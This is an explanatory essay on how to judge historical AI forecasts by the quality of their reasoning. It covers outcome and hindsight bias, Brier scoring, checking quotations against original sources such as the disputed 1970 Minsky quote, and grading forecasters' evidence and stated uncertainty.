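# Judging Past AI Predictions by Their Reasoning at the Time

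## Why a failed prediction may have been a reasonable one

Alan Turing made a prediction about artificial intelligence (AI) in 1950, the organisers of the first AI conference made another in 1955, and scientists, philosophers and journalists have made them ever since. Many of the famous ones failed, and people often cite those failures as a reason to distrust anyone who forecasts AI now. In process-based evaluation, a judge instead grades a forecaster on what evidence they had, what they inferred from it and how much uncertainty they admitted, whether or not the prediction came true. The judge works ex ante, as someone who does not yet know the outcome.

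In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed to bring ten people to Dartmouth College for two months. They expected a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language and to improve themselves. The problems turned out to be vastly harder than they thought. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call the proposal "wildly inaccurate" but think it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time. The four were as close to AI experts as anyone was then. Some of them had built working computers, and they had divided the problem into sensible parts.

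Armstrong and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem that needs new ideas, which makes it very hard to predict when it will be solved. If someone had picked a year for the proof at random and a proof had appeared that year, the guess would have been right, but the guesser would have had no better grounds for choosing that year than any other. Anyone who ranks forecasters by results alone would still place the guesser above the Dartmouth group and rely on the guesser for the next forecast.

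### Four combinations

In the history of AI, some predictions based on sound reasoning came true and others failed, and the same goes for predictions based on unsound reasoning. Two of the examples below come from a 1965 paper by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of the field.

| | Came true | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | Dreyfus's warning that the ambiguity of human language would give computers serious trouble | The Dartmouth proposal |
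| **Unsound reasoning** | A date for human-level AI, chosen on almost no basis, that happens to be correct | Dreyfus's leap from those difficulties to the claim that computers might be near their limit |

A forecaster can name the right date for human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can, by luck. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 forecasts of its arrival, published between 1950 and 2012, and thought them little better than random guesses. Even without the dates beyond 2100, the forecasts had a standard deviation of 26 years, and those by experts did not differ visibly from the rest. With dates scattered that widely, some forecaster is likely to have named the right year or one close to it, whatever the year turns out to be, so being right would tell us very little about that person's skill.

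Dreyfus appears in two cells because we grade individual claims, and an author can make a good claim and a bad one a few pages apart. His case also shows that judging the process doesn't reliably identify which forecasts will turn out right. Armstrong and colleagues credit him with being right about ambiguity for the right reasons, but still think readers in 1965 had good grounds to doubt him, because he was an outsider contradicting people who knew the machines. By every reasonable measure available then, the Dartmouth group deserved more confidence than Dreyfus did, yet his prediction turned out better than theirs. A reasonable forecast is one that deserved belief on the evidence, even if no one could safely have relied on it.

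### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision or forecast better when it turns out well than when it turns out badly, even where the result should not count. It is hard to demonstrate because a result is sometimes fair evidence about a decision. If a surgeon's patient dies, the surgeon may have overlooked something that the observer cannot see. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tried to rule this out. In five studies, they told undergraduates everything relevant that a decision maker had known, including any known probabilities, and then varied the outcome.

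In one experiment, forty students considered a man who could take $200 for certain or gamble on an 80% chance of $300, with nothing otherwise. They rated the quality of his thinking on a scale from −30 to +30, on the understanding that a fair roulette wheel decided the gamble and that he had no inside information. When he gambled and won, they gave him +7.5 on average. When he gambled and lost, they gave him −6.5. The gamble was worth $240 on average, which is a point in its favour, though a cautious person might still prefer the certain $200. The result of the spin changes neither consideration. The gamble's result affected the ratings even when he took the $200. His rating was 15.1 if he then learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if he learned that it would have won.

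In their fourth study, on medical decisions, Baron and Hershey checked whether the students had taken "a good decision" to mean "a decision with a good result". They asked the students whether the outcome ought to count, and used only the ratings of those who said it should not. The bias remained, and it also affected how competent the students expected the physician to be in future.

The fifth study is the most relevant to deciding whom to trust. Students imagined a partner who chose between two decks of cards for both of them, and each would win $20 if the partner drew a red card. One deck was ordinary and the other held an unknown mix. In one version, the partner drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense after a black card, because the card was some evidence that the unknown deck was mostly black. After a red card, the partner had a reason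 to stay with the unknown deck. The partner who drew black and lost had therefore reasoned better than the one who drew red and won. Among the students who read about the loser, 12 became less willing to let the partner choose for them again and 3 became more willing. Among those who read about the winner, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing. People choosing which AI forecaster to listen to are in much the same position.

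Baron and Hershey's samples were small, with only 20 people in the first study. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) registered their plan in advance and repeated part of that study with 692 people. The participants read about a man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but it kills 8% of the people who have it. Each participant saw one version of the story, so nobody could compare a success with a failure. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated the decision to operate at 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed.

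That is a large gap, although it comes from a single scenario. Most of these participants thought the outcome should count, so giving a lower mark after a failed operation was at least consistent with their own standard. Only 44 said it should not count, and they gave 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Although this group is small, its marks are more telling because its members departed from a rule they had endorsed.

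### Hindsight bias

The students in the roulette example could not misjudge the odds, because they had them in writing. A modern reader judging a prediction from 1955 has to reconstruct how likely success looked at the time, while already knowing what happened. That knowledge can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was. Hindsight bias can combine with outcome bias, so that the reader marks the forecaster down once for missing a failure that now seems easy to foresee, and again for the failure itself.

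*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes the classic experiments from 1975. Students read a short passage about the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then gave a probability to each of four possible results. Those who did not know the result put a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. This was the widest gap in the experiment. Over 24 such comparisons, some of which used invented results, the average rise was 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and the average rise was still 9.2 points.

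Knowing the result also changed which facts looked important. The passage mentioned that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one group of students, those who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.78 for relevance on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. The same thing can easily happen to readers of old AI papers. Once they know that language proved hard for computers, every early remark about its difficulty reads like an ignored warning.

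People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Afterwards, when they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. Even an honest forecaster's later account of what they meant is therefore poor evidence.

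The usual size of hindsight bias is less clear than its fame suggests. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the result, and only a small effect when all its comparisons were combined. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that hindsight inflates every judgment of a past forecast by ten points.

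In his own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might help. Although tentative, the second finding is the best practical reason to go back to the documents and work out in detail what a forecaster knew, since resolving to be fair is unlikely to be enough.

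### What one result can show about a 70% forecast

Before the 2016 US presidential election, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 30% chance of winning. Trump won. In WNYC Studios' *Can We Trust the Polls?*, the interviewer reminded Silver that a lot of people had then wanted to run him out of town. Silver replied that his forecast had been great, because very few others had given Trump as high a chance.

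The 2016 election result cannot settle whether Silver was right to give Clinton a 70% chance of winning. If 70% was the right probability, she would still lose three times in ten, and 2016 may have been one of those times. Her loss is also consistent with 70% having been far too high. Silver could still fairly claim to have done better than people who had given Trump almost no chance.

Calibration, the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the claims come true, can be tested, but only with many claims. If a well-calibrated forecaster makes a great many claims at 70%, about 70% of them will come true. But if a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes only ten independent claims at 70%, there is about a 15% chance that five or fewer will come true, in which case the forecaster will look overconfident through bad luck alone. Presidential elections happen only once every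 four years, and Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, stress how hard it is to evaluate the calibration of election forecasters. There is even less evidence for judging the calibration of someone who has published only one date for human-level AI.

Where there are enough forecasts, the usual measure is the Brier score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for weather forecasters. In the version now common for yes-or-no questions, one writes the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts it from the stated probability, squares the difference, and averages over all the forecasts:

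$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability, $x_i$ is the result and $n$ is the number of forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. (Brier also counted the probability of the event not happening, so his own figures are twice as large.)

Say that seven of ten events happen, and that three people forecast all ten:

- The first says 70% every time. Seven forecasts score 0.09 each and three score 0.49 each, for an average of 0.21.
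- The second says 100% every time. Seven forecasts score 0 and three score 1, for an average of 0.30.
- The third says 50% every time and scores 0.25.

The second forecaster was right seven times out of ten but still scored worse than the third, who in effect gave no opinion. The score penalizes false certainty heavily, as Brier intended. He wrote that forecasters who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would soon find that they were fooling nobody but themselves.

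The Brier score measures more than calibration. Brier worked through ten real forecasts, covering ten occasions on which it rained three times. Someone who said 30% every time would have matched the frequency of rain and scored 0.21, but would not have helped anyone tell the wet occasions from the dry ones. The actual forecaster got a better score, about 0.10, by mostly giving high chances of rain on the wet occasions and low chances on the dry ones.

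A single miss counts more against a forecaster who claimed near-certainty. An event with a true probability of 99% fails to happen one time in a hundred, so one failure is good reason to doubt the estimate, and one failure disproves a claim of 100%. Many early AI predictions gave no probability. Readers naturally take a flat statement as a confident one, and if the forecaster meant it that way, the miss counts against them. The Dartmouth proposal is open to that criticism. Armstrong and colleagues thought the proposal would have seemed ideal if it had included some doubt about which parts of the programme might turn out to be hard.

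### The order of work

To keep the result out of the grade, a judge has to work in a particular order. The judge first fixes the claim in the words the forecaster published at the time, then establishes what the forecaster knew and what they could have found out with reasonable effort. Next, the judge grades the reasoning, including the stated uncertainty, while setting the result aside as far as possible. The judge considers the outcome only after that, since it can be fair evidence about things the judge has no other way to see, or when there is a series of similar forecasts to compare. Last, the judge decides how much to trust the forecaster, which requires more than one graded claim. A reader who had seen only Dreyfus's remarks on ambiguity would have trusted him too much on the limits of computers.

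## Establishing what was actually predicted

Most people come across old predictions about AI in later books, magazine articles and online lists, where the wording and the date have often changed. Judging a prediction therefore starts with finding the original text and its date, then reading the passage around the claim and working out what would have had to happen for it to be true. Checking the source this way changes how two of the most quoted failures in the history of AI look. One supposed forecaster denied having made the prediction, and the other made his in an essay that also predicted plenty of work for people.

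### Minsky in *Life* magazine

In November 1970, *Life* published an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The journalist had also talked to Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the four organisers of the Dartmouth conference. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) quotes Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then begin to educate itself and become a genius within months.

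Taken at face value, this forecast is easy to score because it names a level of ability and a latest date, 1978. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online list of failed predictions, scores it this way, recording it as made in 1970, due in 1978, and wrong. The entry omits Minsky's denial.

Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, collected the evidence against the quotation. The AI historians Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier report that Minsky protested in writing after the article appeared. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up". Bertram Raphael, a leader of the Shakey project who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many of the direct quotes in the article were imaginary or completely out of context.

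Raphael also disputed the opening scene, in which Darrach watches Shakey search several rooms for a platform, push a ramp up to it, climb the ramp and knock a block to the floor. According to Raphael, his group was changing computer systems at the time and never demonstrated anything for Darrach. Cyberneticzoo's *1967 – "Shakey"*, a history of the robot, records that Shakey did a very similar task in October 1969, and that the team then replaced almost everything except the vehicle by the end of 1971. So the feat was real, and the timing fits Raphael's account. If Raphael was right, Darrach claimed to have watched a demonstration he never saw.

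The article also has more obvious mistakes. Darrach misspells the robot's name throughout and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". He also thinks that Shakey, with the right equipment, could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, although Crevier says it could barely get down a straight corridor. Getting names wrong is careless, but it doesn't show that Darrach invented a quotation. Raphael's testimony is more relevant, but both he and Minsky had reason to disown an embarrassing article.

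It is harder to say what Minsky did believe in 1970. In the 1997 interview, he said he had agreed with John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find Minsky citing that range before 1981, or McCarthy giving a similar one before 1977. By then the field had been through several disappointing years, and people tend to misremember their own forecasts once they know the outcome. For that reason, Armstrong and colleagues would have a judge use only the prediction as written at the time and ignore the author's later clarifications. But that rule assumes the forecaster wrote the text, and Darrach wrote this one. Minsky's protest would be better evidence than his memories, since he made it when the article came out, but in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy.

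A judge can safely record only that *Life* attributed the forecast to Minsky and that he denied it. Anyone who wants to grade Minsky can use what he published himself. In 1967, he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That forecast was also optimistic, but it allowed for decades of work.

### Simon on the work machines could do

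Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", which made his deadline 1980. The sentence comes from an essay about whether machines would manage the corporation, which he republished in a 1965 book. It is usually misdated. RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) and Boys Who Cried AI both date it to 1965, while American Heritage (2001) places it around 1967 and reports that Simon promised such machines by 1985. The correct date matters for judging his reasoning because he had five years' less research to draw on in 1960 than in 1965.

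The sentence comes from a passage about comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker should do what they are relatively best at, even if someone else is better at everything. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes Simon's illustration. Suppose that computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. An hour of computer time can then save either a thousand hours of bookkeepers' work or a hundred hours of stenographers' work. A firm with limited computer time will use it for arithmetic and keep its stenographers, even though the computer is faster. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involved rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, or dealing with others face to face.

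Because of this passage, Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was talking about anything like human-level AI. That seems a little too generous. As Langlois explains, comparative advantage determines who will do the work, even if machines are better at all of it. Simon himself separated what machines could do from who would do the work, beginning one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically". He was bolder elsewhere in the essay, writing that in much less than twenty-five years it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". He also said he would be surprised if machines had not matched the brain's problem-solving abilities within ten years. He thought eyes, hands and legs would be harder to replace, which fits his longer deadline for "any work".

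One essay therefore contains several predictions, and they did not all turn out the same way:

| Simon's claim in 1960 | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machines match the brain at solving problems and handling information | About 1970 | Failed |
| Machines are technically able to do any work a person can do | 1980 | Failed |
| People keep the jobs that need flexible senses and movement, judgment or personal contact | About 1980 | Held up remarkably well, in Langlois's view |

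Even in context, the famous sentence is a failed forecast about technology, but it cannot be read as a forecast that machines would have taken everybody's job by 1980.

### Four types of prediction

Armstrong and colleagues count any statement about future AI as a prediction if it could turn out to be false. They sort predictions into four types. Each type fails in a different way, so a judge needs to know which type a prediction is. The examples below are theirs, and the first uses the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation.

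| Type | Example | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline or outcome | An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000 | The year ends and no AI has passed |
| Scenario | If anyone creates a human-level AI that costs little to copy and run, mass unemployment will follow | Someone builds one and most people keep their jobs |
| Plan | People can build AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer | Someone carries out the plan properly and it does not work |
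| Claim about an obstacle | Nobody can build AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge | Someone builds AI without it |

(Armstrong and colleagues call the last type "issues and metastatements", and it also covers general claims about the field or about how AIs will behave.)

Only a timeline can be proved wrong just by the passage of time. The unemployment scenario depends on cheap human-level AI, so it would still be untested if decades went by without one, and high unemployment from some other cause would not confirm it. Claims about obstacles are often the hardest to settle, because if nobody has built the machine, the obstacle may be real or people may need more time or money.

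Armstrong and colleagues class the Dartmouth proposal as a plan because it set out what ten people could achieve working together for two months. In a comment on Armstrong's *AI prediction case study 1*, a forum version of the same analysis, one reader compared the proposal to an estimate for an industrial project, with a scope, a workforce and a schedule. The commenter wanted to judge it against other ambitious scientific and industrial projects, and thought people usually adjust such estimates to suit the deadline and the budget. Someone in 1955 could have raised that doubt without knowing anything about computers. Readers could easily miss the doubt if the proposal were grouped with predictions of when human-level AI would arrive.

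### Making a vague claim testable

Many predictions are too vague to score, so the judge has to restate them. Armstrong and colleagues recommend finding the most reasonable version that could be false, and only later asking whether it is true. They warn against two tricks from Schopenhauer's guide to winning arguments: broadening an opponent's claim and narrowing one's own.

The computer scientist Bruce Edmonds argued that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This rules out very little, though at first it sounds like a proof that AI is impossible. A machine could still do better than any human in every situation a human would ever meet, so scoring Edmonds's claim as a prediction that human-level AI would never arrive would stretch it.

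A judge can also weaken a claim too much. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not see the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a true statement that a consistent formal system cannot prove. His claim is hard to test because it sets no limit on what a machine could do. Armstrong and colleagues extract a weaker prediction, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs. This is more useful, but Lucas might well have rejected it as a version of his view. The judge should record it as a restatement and, if it comes true, give Lucas no credit for the claim that AI is impossible.

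Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* points to a way round some of the vagueness. If a forecast comes out false on every reasonable reading, or true on every reasonable reading, a judge can score it without deciding exactly what the forecaster meant. Applied to three early statements, the test gives three different results:

- **Minsky in 1967.** A generation might mean anything from 20 to 35 years, which puts the deadline between 1987 and 2002. Even in 2002, no machine could do most of the intellectual work that people do, so on any reasonable reading the problem was not "substantially solved". The judge can mark this one false.
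- **Minsky in 1961.** He wrote that within our lifetime machines "may surpass us in general intelligence". He was 33 then, and he died in 2016. Since "may" is compatible with either outcome, nobody can score the statement. Changing "may" to "will" would produce a failed forecast, but Minsky did not make it.
- **Simon and Allen Newell in 1957.** In a talk that Simon gave for them both, he said that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had. He gave no date. He did give one for chess, saying that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and the judge can score that as a failure. It would be wrong to borrow the ten years for the broader claim, and just as wrong to defend the claim by saying that a visible future could last for centuries.

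Other fields have the same problem. When Open Philanthropy checked the accuracy of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, it found that many were too imprecise to score. One from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether that would include a machine that did well only on IQ tests, or one that beat people at chess. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is much easier to check.

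Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. In 1967, someone predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers who tried to check the prediction found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. The forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Open Philanthropy learned little about how accurate long-range forecasts tend to be. Anyone who wants a success rate for early AI forecasters faces similar obstacles.

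### What collections leave out

The best-known collection of AI predictions comes from Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. They searched the online literature and found 257 predictions, including the 95 timelines that Armstrong and colleagues analysed. Over a third of those timelines put the arrival of AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. This pattern appeared among experts, non-experts, and people whose predicted dates had already passed. The pattern alone does not show that AI researchers have always thought they were about twenty years away.

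But the people in such a collection are not a fair sample of AI researchers. Muehlhauser looked at 65 individual forecasts in a collection that grew out of the institute's search, and found that about 70% of them came from three groups:

- Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- Eighteen came from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, many of whom met on the same mailing lists.
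- Twenty-three came from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, carried out in 2011 and 2012.

(That leaves 19 others, although Muehlhauser's page gives 29, which doesn't fit the total.)

The futurists discussed these questions among themselves for years, so eighteen similar dates from them are much weaker evidence than eighteen independent opinions. Kruel's interviewees were more varied, including a mathematician, a historian and a neurobiologist, but they all answered much the same questions at about the same time. The searchers also had links to both groups. Their institute had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was active on one of the mailing lists. Muehlhauser suspects that people with contacts in machine learning might have found rather different forecasts.

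The collection also has a long gap, with only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. It therefore doesn't show what most researchers expected in those years, and the histories Muehlhauser read suggest that they had become wary of predicting human-level AI at all. Finally, much of the collection rests on secondary sources, which Muehlhauser often found to differ from the originals. The cluster at 15 to 25 years may reflect a real habit among people who publish dates, but it is poor evidence about everyone else.

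People who had doubts and kept quiet about them are the most likely to be missing from the record. Most early AI papers contain no predictions about how fast the field would progress. Muehlhauser thinks that many of their authors may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky but had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, another of the Dartmouth organisers, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came at all. He gave no year, so his view could not be plotted on a chart of dates. In a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy and Minsky tried to make John Pierce of Bell Labs more optimistic. He sensibly replied that he did not know what was going to happen, an answer that databases of timelines have no way to record.

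Some cautious people also published numbers, but theirs are less quotable. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported an estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He allowed five years to develop close cooperation between people and computers and fifteen years to use it, then added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". In the first survey of computer scientists working in or near AI, in 1972, 42% expected human-level machines to take more than fifty years.

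A list of failed predictions makes the problem worse, because it includes only forecasts that failed. Suppose that a hundred scientists had a view about human-level AI in 1965, that ten published predictions that it would arrive before 1990, and that the other ninety privately expected it to take much longer. The list would contain only the ten, so everyone on it would have been wrong, even though ninety of the hundred scientists were right. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so we cannot use such a list to work out how often AI researchers were wrong.

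### Signs that this step has gone wrong

Some mistakes are easy to spot in a finished assessment:

- **Nobody has checked the wording against the original.** Even careful people slip. In Darrach's article the machine "will begin to" educate itself, while in Muehlhauser's copy of the passage it "will be able to".
- **The date is that of a later printing.** Simon gave the talk about a "visible future" in 1957, as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) notes. In a hostile review, Joseph Weizenbaum (1983), in *The Computer in Your Future*, dated the same words to 1958.
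- **A similar line turns up elsewhere with a different date.** American Heritage has Minsky saying in 1967 that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". In Darrach's article, three years later, he says that if we're lucky they might keep us as pets, and he gives no deadline. He may have said both, but a judge should find the first in its original source before holding him to the ten years.
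- **The short version is stronger than the long one.** Armstrong and colleagues describe Turing at one point as expecting a 30% pass rate on his test by 2000, and at another as predicting that an AI would pass it by then.
- **A range has turned into a single year.** In 1959, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That means any time from about 1972 to 1989, and he made it conditional on success within a century. An entry that said "1979" would lose all of this.
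- **The reading depends on who made the prediction.** To stop an author's reputation from affecting the assessment of a non-expert's prediction, Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that it came from someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. The same exercise works here. If a judge would have read the sentence more mildly coming from a friend, the restated claim is probably too strong.

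## Grading the reasoning without using hindsight

Once a judge has the forecaster's own words and their date, the next step is to grade the reasoning. People often defend a failed forecast as reasonable for its time, which can mean two things. Under the *knowledge standard*, a forecast is reasonable if it follows from what the forecaster knew. Under the *diligence standard*, it must also be consistent with what a careful person could have found out at the time.

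### What they knew and what they could have found

In 1955, nobody had discovered that parsing English would be much harder for a computer than the mathematics it could already do. The Dartmouth organisers could not have looked this up, so not knowing it doesn't count against them under either standard. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that philosophers had long described how complex and subtle the human mind is. If the organisers had never come across that work, their ignorance of it would count against them under the diligence standard but not the knowledge standard.

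The knowledge standard is right for judging how well somebody thinks, because a person who draws sensible conclusions from poor information will probably do the same with better information. It is also fairer to someone who was answering a journalist's question on the spot. The diligence standard suits anyone who spoke as an expert, advised a government or asked for money, because they were inviting other people to rely on them. Courts treat professionals similarly when they consider what a defendant ought to have known. A reader deciding whom to trust today should normally use the diligence standard too, because a forecaster who reasons well but never checks anything is not much use.

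Hindsight distorts the diligence standard more, because a warning that proved right seems easy to find afterwards. A reader in 1955 would have had to pick it out from others that turned out to be wrong. To limit this problem, the judge can list the sources a careful person would have consulted at the time, such as the main journals, the known critics and the records of similar projects, before checking which proved right. The misleading sources have to stay on the list, because a diligent person would have read those too.

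### A grading sheet

The sheet below combines ideas from Armstrong and colleagues and from research on forecasting tournaments. Nobody has tested it as a whole on predictions about AI.

| What to grade | A good mark | A poor mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence sought** | The forecaster looked for evidence on both sides and gives sources that a reader can check | The forecaster mentions a few recent successes, or nothing at all |
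| **Reference class** | The forecaster names similar past cases, reports how they turned out and explains why they are comparable | The forecaster treats the case as unique, or picks only the cases that suit the conclusion |
| **Hidden assumptions** | The forecaster spells out what has to be true for the forecast to hold | The forecaster goes from "computers are getting faster" to "computers will think" with nothing in between |
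| **Uncertainty stated** | The forecaster gives a probability or a range, and says which parts are least certain | The forecaster says flatly that something will happen, or never can |
| **Answers to critics** | The forecaster puts the best objection fairly, then answers it or becomes less confident | The forecaster ignores the objections or makes fun of the people who raised them |
| **Later revision** | The forecaster changes the forecast when new evidence arrives, and admits to the change | The forecaster keeps moving the date back without explanation, or claims to have meant something else |

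The judge can give each row 0, 1 or 2 marks, and should leave a row blank if the forecaster had no chance to earn marks on it, for example because the source is a two-line quotation. It is better not to add the marks up, because a total would treat the six rows as equally important, and we have no evidence that they are.

Hidden assumptions are the hardest to grade, because the forecaster may not know about them. Armstrong and colleagues find one in John Lucas's argument from Gödel sentences that AI is impossible. Lucas was comparing people with a formal system, which has every consequence of its rules built in. A real program can't instantly prove everything its rules allow, and neither can a person. So Lucas had to assume that such a program would behave more like an ideal formal system than like a person. He may have been right, but if the assumption had been stated, the two sides could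 have argued about it instead of about AI in general. Armstrong and colleagues think a judge may supply assumptions the forecaster never had in mind, as long as the aim is to find the real disagreement and not to score points.

The last row needs separate treatment because it covers events after the forecast. A careful forecast made in 1960 is still careful even if the forecaster defended it dishonestly in 1980. The judge should compare each revision with the evidence available on the day it was made, and use the result to grade the forecaster, not the original forecast.

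### How much to credit expert judgement

Few AI forecasts are complete arguments. A forecaster might use the trend in computer speed to work out when machines will reach a certain power, and then rely on instinct for how much power a thinking machine needs. Whether that instinct deserves credit depends mainly on the task, according to the research that Armstrong and colleagues review. The psychologist James Shanteau listed the relevant conditions in 1992. Experts tend to do well on tasks that they repeat often, get feedback on and can break into parts. They also do better when judging things rather than behaviour, and when what they are judging doesn't keep changing. They tend to do badly on unique problems, and when they disagree about what they are looking at.

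A weather forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow learns within a day whether the forecast was right, but someone who predicted in 1970 that human-level AI would arrive by 2000 had to wait thirty years. Armstrong and colleagues found that only one item on Shanteau's list clearly favours forecasts of AI's arrival, namely that people expect some errors.

Some expert forecasts about AI are stronger than others. A forecaster can improve the conditions for good judgment by dividing the problem into smaller questions, some of which may have answers soon. Armstrong and colleagues also cite evidence that experts often do better by designing a simple model and letting it produce the forecast than by giving their overall impression. Expertise can also help with long-range forecasts. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues,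 2024) examined judgments made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on every topic.

### Effort and insight

Some problems can be solved with enough work and money. Armstrong and colleagues call this work "grind", and note that managers can often estimate quite well how long it will take, provided they are not working on the project themselves. Other problems need a new idea, and forecasters have very little evidence for predicting when someone will have it. Most problems fall between these extremes. Anyone who predicts a date for human-level AI by extending a trend in computing power is assuming that it needs only grind, and should lose marks if they don't argue for that assumption. Armstrong and colleagues think that forecasts about brain emulation (scanning a human brain and running a copy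 on a computer) are among the few that argue for it convincingly.

Armstrong and colleagues, writing in 2014, used the Riemann hypothesis, then still unproved, as their example of a problem needing insight. Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof does not count against Armstrong and colleagues, because they had argued that its date was hard to predict, not that it was a long way off.

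The distinction between insight and effort is harder to apply if machines can come up with new ideas, because people can then get some of the insight they need by paying for more computing. A problem that once needed a brilliant mathematician becomes partly a matter of effort. Anyone forecasting now should therefore say how far they are counting on AI to solve the remaining problems. It would be unfair to expect a forecaster in 1965 to have known how well this would work.

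### Rerunning history

Other forecasts extend a past pattern without explaining its cause. Their assumptions are hard to find because the forecaster has stated hardly any. For these cases, Armstrong (2012), in *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*, proposed imagining that history had gone slightly differently and checking whether the forecast would still have worked.

Suppose that a forecaster uses a past trend *T* to make a prediction *P*, and that the real outcome will be *O*. There are two ways to test the link between them:

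- Change history so that *T* is different, and *P* with it, while *O* stays the same.
- Change history so that *O* is different, while *T* and *P* stay the same.

If either is easy to do without contradicting what we know about how the world works, the trend is probably a poor guide to the outcome.

Armstrong tried this on a model by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson treated the development of human brains, hunting, farming and industry as a series of jumps in the rate of growth. Their timing led him to expect another jump about three centuries after the Industrial Revolution, with the economy then doubling every week or two. He thought only AI or brain emulation could plausibly cause this.

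The trend could easily have been different. A different climate might have kept people hunting for much longer, and more species suitable for farming might have let them settle down sooner. Hanson's method would then have given another date, though it is hard to see why the number of animals people could tame would affect the difficulty of building an AI. Armstrong could also imagine the same history of farming and industry leading to a different outcome. If human brains had been easier to preserve and slice, scientists might have managed to copy one in the 1960s or 1970s. He concluded that Hanson's model failed the test. Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, passed because he could not think of a modest change, such as an early bankruptcy at Intel, that would clearly have stopped it.

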